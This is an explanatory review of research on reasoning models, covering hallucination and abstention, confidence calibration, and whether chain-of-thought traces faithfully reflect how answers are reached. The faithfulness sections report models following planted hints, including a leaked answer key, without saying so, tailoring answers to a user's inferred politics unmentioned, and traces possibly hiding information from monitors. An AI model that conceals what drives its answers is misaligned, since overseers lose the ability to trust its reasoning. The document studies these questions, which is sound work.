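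Longer thinking raised or lowered the number of wrong answers mostly by changing how often the models declined to answer. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, 95 percent of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong when it thought for longer, it declined 93 percent and answered the rest correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that long reasoning causes confirmation bias. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", citing a list on a website it could not open. Their broader evidence is weaker. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, that answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through at low effort and 17 percent at high effort, which they take to mean that it appears earlier at high effort. But the model's high-effort traces were over eight times as long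 on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer.

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it did on the theory-of-mind tests. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers with and without thinking on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Thinking changed 11.7 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5 percent from right to wrong, so the model lost about one in seven of the answers it got right without thinking. For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

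The 7.5 percent figure probably overstates the harm. Wang and colleagues counted declined answers as wrong, so in some of these cases the model may have become more cautious. The models also choose tokens partly at random, so some answers would change if the same mode ran twice.

To fix this, they modified GRPO, a training algorithm that compares a group of outputs for the same question. Each group contained six thinking and two non-thinking answers, so a reasoning trace scored badly if the model would have done better by answering directly. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over six tests rose from 27.6 to 29.6 percent, compared with 27.9 percent after ordinary GRPO on the same questions.

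### Visible worlds and invented terms

A model can also be wrong about information it has just read. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about small simulated worlds that had been described to them: a grid of rooms and objects, a chessboard, and the record of a software agent's work in a computer terminal. A program supplied the correct answers. Perceptual questions were about what is there, and causal questions were about what would happen, such as which parts of a room will be under water after a few more steps. The table shows error rates in percent without thinking and with a medium level of thinking.

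| World | Model | Perceptual, off | Perceptual, on | Causal, off | Causal, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Grid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| Grid | GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.7 | 18.1 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
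| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 18.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

In the grid, thinking made the Claude models better at perceptual questions and worse at causal ones, while GPT-5.5 barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that causal answers got worse because simulating future events gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states. But causal errors fell in chess and the terminal, so this does not seem to be a general effect of thinking. The large gains elsewhere may partly reflect the set-up, since models without thinking generally had only 256 tokens for a response, which left little room to reason.

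In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a very large collection of text. They counted a response as a hallucination unless it declined to answer or denied that the thing exists. Both ways of counting give the same rate here, because declining and denying are the only right answers.

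At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b treated an invented term as real 4 percent of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether it existed, but 55 percent of the time when they asked what it meant. At medium effort, the second figure fell to 41 percent. However, the researchers counted only finished answers, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before finishing, so the 55 and 41 percent figures may cover different questions.

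They also report that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but the models they compared differ in many ways. On the meaning of invented terms, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 67 percent, compared with 11 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 87 percent for Gemma 3 12B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

### Search and the freedom to decline

Access to search explains much of the disagreement among these studies. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without the tool, a nearly 20-fold increase in reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. A model with search can use extra thinking to find and compare evidence.

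Search also helps models spot errors already in a text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted false details in passages and asked models to find them. Thinking helped five Qwen3 models, and search results generally helped them more. In one case, a model with thinking on noticed that a passage wrongly described Samsung televisions as running LG's operating system, which it could do because it had the relevant fact. Search can supply facts that a model lacks, although weaker models did not always use the results well.

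Studies also differ in how freely they let a model decline to answer. The main harm that Zhao and colleagues found was that longer thinking turned declined questions into wrong answers. This harm can't be measured if the model answers every question, and the total number of wrong answers is then much higher. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the instruction to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B got more than 90 percent of SimpleQA questions wrong.

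The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model guessed. On its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, the late-2026 figures were:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

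The figure for Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Two of the strongest reasoning models guess at least half the time at maximum effort, so reasoning alone doesn't fix the problem. Gemini's low figures show that strong models can also learn to decline to answer.

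Answering more questions correctly wouldn't easily make up for a gap this large. Argon gives wrong answers to at most 4 percent of all questions, so Astra would have to get more than 93 percent of the test right to keep its wrong answers that low. The figures don't isolate the effect of thinking, because the models also differ in their training.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that always answers can still be useful if it says how sure it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives one of three levels of confidence each time:

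| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 11 points. This model is overconfident, since its average confidence is 76 percent but only 65 percent of its answers are right. A low calibration error doesn't by itself make confidence useful. If its confidence were 65 percent for every answer, the calibration error would be zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to check.

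Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as they reasoned, and worsened when the researchers removed passages in which the model backtracked or tried another approach. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

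Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. The reasoning models they tested often reported more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers, and deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Reviewing their own traces improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Don't Think Twice!*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) also found that larger thinking budgets increased overconfidence, though on a slightly different task in which models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health.

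These results can all be true because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while the other two teams compared more reasoning with less. Zhao and colleagues also found, for wrong answers, that most of the benefit came from turning thinking on rather than from adding more of it. It also matters how much of an improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. If a model always claims 90 percent confidence and its accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, its calibration error halves, even though it is no better at telling which answers are wrong.

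Developers can train for calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer and used the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. For example, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns −0.27 on average if the model claims 90 percent confidence, and +0.09 if it claims 30 percent. An ordinary reward for right answers pays 0.30 in both cases. At the best *q*, the expected reward is *p*², so the model still gains from being right more often. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, while their version improved it without reducing accuracy.

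### When models should decline

The same reward gives a model little incentive to decline to answer. Saying "I don't know" with zero confidence earns nothing, so a model does slightly better by giving a guess that is unlikely to be right and accurately reporting its low confidence. The user or the product then has to filter out answers that are too uncertain to use.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most training and testing encourages guessing, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than declining to answer. Even the remedy by Wang and colleagues penalizes both equally. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, so guessing raises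 the average score only if the model is right more than three times in four.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that models should often decline, including ones with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24 percent on average, even in maths and science, where reasoning models get most of their training.

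This evidence is about a way of training models, which is different from turning on thinking in a finished model. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, turning on thinking made GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B decline much more often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish questions that have no solution from those that do, but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones, which suggests that part of the problem lies in what models say.

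Later models still sometimes answer when they should decline. In the terminal world of HalluWorld, some questions had no answer in the record. GPT-5.5 wrongly gave a definite answer to 19 percent of these without thinking, 23 percent at medium effort and 16 percent at high effort. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mostly interferes with abstention. But there were only about 105 such questions, so the difference between no thinking and medium effort is about four questions.

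Declining too often is also a failure. Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only when sure, but had to drop the instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them refuse more than 80 percent of questions. In PhantomBench, the models that were best at declining questions about invented terms also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Jung and Gonen checked by hand 64 responses in which a model declined to answer, and 17 percent still included false information about related things.

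Taking a majority vote over several attempts reduces wrong answers more consistently than a longer trace does. Zhao and colleagues tried this on five models, and all five gave fewer wrong answers with 15 attempts than with one. The drop was 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the models, because when the vote removed a wrong answer, it usually replaced it with "I don't know" rather than the correct answer. Using 15 attempts also takes about 15 times as much computation.

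## Whether the written steps drive the answer

Even when writing out steps improves an answer, the reasons in those steps may not be the ones that produced it. A model could reach an answer before writing any steps and then write a justification, or it could do useful computation while writing text that describes something else. Researchers test for this in three main ways: they plant a hint in the question and check whether the written steps mention it, they change the steps and see whether the answer changes, and they examine the model's internal state to find out when it reached an answer.

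### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the professor.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

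In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space.

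*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written hint. The table shows the percentage of traces that two grading methods counted as acknowledging the hint. One method used Claude Sonnet 4. The other used a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models when the search found nothing.

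| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
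| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed it | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

Claude's figures for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B scored 56.3 percent and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0 percent, though both have 32 billion parameters.

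Some of the switches may have happened by chance. Young also tried a sixth hint, which put the wrong option first in the list without adding any text, and there were only 186 switches. If chance caused about that many for every hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row. In those cases, a trace that didn't mention the earlier conversation would be accurate.

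Testing only misleading hints could also overstate how often models acknowledge hints in their traces. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model may acknowledge a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with the rest of its reasoning.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

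Suppose a trace begins, "The professor says C, but let me check", and then gives other reasons for C. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement. A stricter grader would check whether the trace gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, and might conclude that it doesn't.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared the graders on the same 10,276 traces. The keyword search alone gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent, between Claude's figure and the rate with the panel added. For the professor hint, the keywords and panel counted 883 traces as faithful that Claude did not, while Claude counted only 2 that they did not. The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keywords and panel, at 98.9 percent, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3 percent.

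Results are hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent for faithfulness in Anthropic's test and 74.8 percent in Young's, even though both used a Claude model as the grader. Young's hints were more explicit, the grading criteria differed, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the tests, so the higher figure is poor evidence that reasoning traces have become more faithful.

Many users see only the final answer, where models acknowledge hints much less often than in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint. The keywords appeared in the trace but not the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, in both in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, used such words in 93 percent of its traces and none of its answers.

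The gap is probably real but overstated. The keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which also appear in ordinary reasoning, so a trace of several thousand words is much more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance.

### Preferences found in emails and files

An assistant that searches a user's email may find information that influences its answer, even if the user never mentioned it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model has to infer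 the user's political leaning.

Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers measured how often the model wrote in its trace that it had decided to tailor the answer to that preference. All 15 models did this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When the researchers asked 11 of the models directly which preference the material showed, each was right more than 80 percent of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the results.

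Instructions helped only somewhat. Asking models to say where relevant information came from narrowed the difference between message and tool in seven of the 15. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points for any model.

Gema and colleagues can't be sure that the preference caused every matching answer. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58 percent of answers matched it, but the model had only two sides to choose from, so some would have matched anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any information about the user. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the absolute rates because the information was worded identically in the message and the tool result.

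### Changing the steps

Hint tests look for something missing from the trace. Researchers can also test whether the written steps affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model whose chains averaged four sentences. The model's answer clearly depended on the steps in one question about an imaginary people called Huhulians. Thirty percent of them own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2 percent of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the written steps, the model continued from there, got 6 percent, found that this wasn't an option and chose 4.67 percent.

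The steps' effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. The full chain changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Steps can also affect answers with little gain in accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, but answers depended on the chain more than they did in any other task except algebra. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the steps than smaller models' answers did.

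Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 more recent models. They call a step *necessary* if the answer changes when they remove it, and *sufficient* if the model gives the same answer after seeing that step alone. Their overall score for a model is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

which is high when the model needs most of its steps and no single step is enough. The table shows the percentage of necessary and sufficient steps for six of the models, on judging film reviews and on grade-school maths.

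| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The results fall into three modes. In *genuine reasoning*, the chain of written steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In *scaffolding*, the chain improves accuracy but no particular step matters. In *decoration*, the chain doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters.

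Steps that affect the answer can still score low if they repeat or support one another. If a review is plainly negative and five steps each note a reason, removing one leaves four that support the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with artificial reviews. When a review contained a single cue, 3 percent of Claude Opus's steps were necessary, compared with 35 percent when the cues conflicted, as in a film with terrible acting and a beautiful story. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, so the low scores are partly due to easy questions.

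A high score isn't always a good sign either. For a review that reads "very, very slow", GPT-5.4's answer stayed negative whichever step the researchers removed. MiniMax-M2.5's answer changed to positive when they removed the step about "very, very" strengthening the criticism. Basu and Chakraborty count this as genuine reasoning, but the review is just as negative without that step, so the change may only show that the model's answer is easily disrupted.

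The o4-mini results raise a similar doubt. The model can solve grade-school problems from scratch, so losing one sentence should rarely change its answer if it still had the question. OpenAI also doesn't release o4-mini's raw traces, so the test covered steps in its visible response.

The example of scaffolding is doubtful too. Kimi-K2.5 scored 2 percent on maths without written steps and 96 percent with them, but without steps it also scored only 3 percent on film reviews, where guessing would get about half right. It was probably failing to return a usable answer. Basu and Chakraborty tried three ways of asking for a direct answer and concluded that the format wasn't the cause, but an inability to reason can't explain a score so far below chance.

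They attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning because o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models stand out. However, they classify Grok-4 as not trained this way partly because of how it behaves, which is circular. They also group GPT-OSS-120B with the general-purpose models, but Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning, and only 0.3 percent of its steps on film reviews were necessary.

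### Reading the answer from inside the model

Changing the steps disturbs the process that researchers want to study. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers partway through a trace. They also stopped the model at the same points and made it answer, and they had a second language model read the text so far and report any answer it indicated. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the first model has largely settled the question while its trace still presents it as open.

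On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with over 90 percent confidence from the start. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. On another question, about the output of a Python 3 command, DeepSeek-R1 at first leaned towards the answer for Python 2. At step 38 of the trace, it noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

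The difference between these examples also appears across whole tests. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate on these questions, as expected if the model is working out the answer in the text. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were much less similar.

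Boppana and colleagues also looked at passages in which the trace backtracks, reconsiders or describes a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These passages made up 2.0 percent of the steps in those traces and 4.5 percent in the others. The difference partly supports the researchers' conclusion that the passages reflect real uncertainty, but they were still nearly half as common in the confident traces. The researchers also found no consistent link between when a trace changed course and when the probe's prediction shifted.

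A confident probe may have detected only a strong leaning toward an answer, which would still change if a later step exposed a problem, as in the Python example. But later steps often make little difference to the answer. On MMLU, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This cut token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

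Steps can also affect the answer only up to a certain point in the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts traces after each step to find where the model reaches its final answer, and reports that probes can reliably detect this point in several model families. Later steps may still help a reader follow the argument.

### Models trained on irrelevant traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the meaning of the steps matters by training models on the wrong ones. They trained small models, with 500 million parameters, to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

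f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each line of a trace gives a cell's coordinates and these two distances, so a program can check whether the trace is valid.

Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on routes alone, but they still sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct route. The researchers then swapped the traces, so that each training example paired a maze and its correct route with the search trace from a different maze. Models trained on these examples performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on kinds of maze that weren't in the training data. Reinforcement learning with GRPO made the routes more accurate without making the traces more valid. *Position* (2025), which discusses the same experiments, suggests that the models may benefit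 from a consistent pattern in the training text that they can learn to fit.

So training on traces can make answers more accurate even when the traces have nothing to do with the problem. This is a reason not to judge a trace by the accuracy of its answer, but it doesn't show that the traces of large models are meaningless. A large model learns how people use words before it learns to write traces, while the maze models learned only about mazes. A maze model's answer is also a list of moves, so the model can do some of its work one step at a time while writing the answer. On tasks such as the seating puzzle, the theorem by He and colleagues shows that irrelevant text can't replace relevant working once the problem is large enough. And when Lanham and colleagues changed a number in their model's steps, the new number carried through to the answer.

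Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models because nobody can formally check a trace written in dozens of pages of ordinary language. That is a good reason, but their study doesn't show whether a large language model would do as well after the same treatment.

### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace condenses a large amount of computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. Even if it omits a hint, the steps it includes may have affected the answer.

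They replaced each trace that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer then changed, the trace had been contributing to it. This happened in over 20 percent of cases in many tests, and in up to 60 percent for one small Llama model. They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace, by combining questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10 percent probability with the original question and trace. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the original trace raises this to 30 percent, the direct effect is 20 points. If keeping the original question but using the trace written under the hint raises it to 40 percent, the effect through the trace is 30 points.

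With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tests, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The traces therefore affected the answers rather than just justifying them afterwards. But this offers readers limited reassurance, because the trace gives reasons for an answer without revealing what led the model to it.

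Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 90 percent for Gemma-3-4B with 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But if a model mentions a hint in only 10 percent of traces, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

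1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

so a large rise is what we would expect anyway. The figure for other kinds of hint stayed low, which they consider evidence against chance, but a lower starting rate could also explain this. Most users see only one trace. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a grader was also poor at spotting mentions. It found only 31 percent of them, and only 36 percent of those it reported were real. They repeated some of the tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

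METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they fail tests of faithfulness, especially when a task is too complex for the model to do without writing out its steps. A model can adopt a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so it need not mention the professor, but when a problem requires a long calculation, the model has to write out at least some of it. Boppana and colleagues' results on GPQA Diamond and Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra fit this view.

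Tests of faithfulness seem to measure different things. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to score better on one test at a time and checked the effect on other tests. Among tests that alter the written chain, training for one improved the score on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. A score on a single test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

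Even a perfect score would not show whether an answer is right, because the written steps can faithfully reflect mistaken reasoning, and the reader still has to find the mistake. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the dependence between steps that a reader would infer from the text with the dependence in the model's own predictions. When the two differed more for the final answer, the model was consistently less certain, but the link between this difference and whether the answer was correct was weak or inconsistent.

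### What developers report

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the companies reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't regularly include it in its safety reports.

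The published results don't show a common trend. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful thinking in automated audits of its models' behaviour, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less faithful than those of an earlier model in some scenarios. OpenAI also reports that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any trace has "greatly expanded". If METR is right that traces are most informative when a model needs them, readers have less reason to trust Astra's traces on those tasks. Google DeepMind describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but that is mostly a claim about how they read.

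Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from hint tests, tests that alter the steps and tests that reword them, before and after the final stages of training. Rewording matters because a model could in principle hide information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in 2023, when paraphrasing the steps left accuracy about the same. For now, outsiders can rarely repeat the developers' tests because developers mostly keep the necessary raw traces private.

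## Whether people can follow the steps

A trace could faithfully record how a model reached its answer and still be useless to someone who can't follow it. Researchers have asked readers to work out how the sentences in a trace depend on one another, rate how easy traces are to follow, and find planted errors. Readers did little better than chance at working out the dependencies, but they found most of the planted errors. The studies set very different tasks and used texts of very different lengths, so these results may not conflict.

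### Guessing which sentence mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each correctly solved 15 grade-school maths problems. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time from each trace and had the model write a later sentence again. The model always chose its most probable token, so any change had to come from the deletion. The researchers counted the later sentence as depending on the deleted one if another language model judged the new version to be very different in meaning from the original.

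They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. In one question, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 metres, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Participants saw the first six sentences of the trace and had to choose the one whose deletion would change the next sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." They had four options:

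- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence repeating the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without that sentence, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find", which participants saw as a hint. B looks right because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres, but deleting it removes no information because the figure is also in the question.

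On average, participants got 29 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best score was 48 percent. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or spent longer on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42 percent).

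Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent, slightly below chance, on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score suggests that plausible wrong options, like B in the sprint question, misled people. However, each model supplied only about 25 questions, so the difference between the scores could come from the particular questions.

Failing to predict the effect of deleting a sentence is very different from missing a wrong calculation. Every trace in the test led to a right answer, so participants had no wrong answers to catch. Some of the dependencies also made no difference to the maths. In a problem about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed a later sentence from "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" to one that began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", but both are ways of finding a quarter of 16.

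Other dependencies were almost impossible to guess. In a problem about buying 16 glasses, deleting the opening words "Okay, let's see" made the model leave out "Wait, is that right?" 17 sentences later. A reader doesn't need to know this to check that eight pairs of glasses at $8 a pair cost $64. Levy and colleagues' results are a good reason not to read a trace as an account of cause and effect inside the model, but they don't show that people can't check the trace's arithmetic.

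### How readers rate raw traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about which events in a passage overlapped in time. Each person saw five examples of one kind of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written after the answer, or steps that a program had built from the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the summaries and explanations. The table shows some of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

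| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers found R1's raw reasoning traces the hardest to follow, though they still rated their ability to follow them above the midpoint of the scale. More strikingly, they found the traces exhausting to read.

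The researchers also fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four, while the program-built steps, which people liked best, were among the worst for training. So the best text for training a model isn't necessarily what people would want to read. This is unsurprising, since DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning mainly for leading to right answers.

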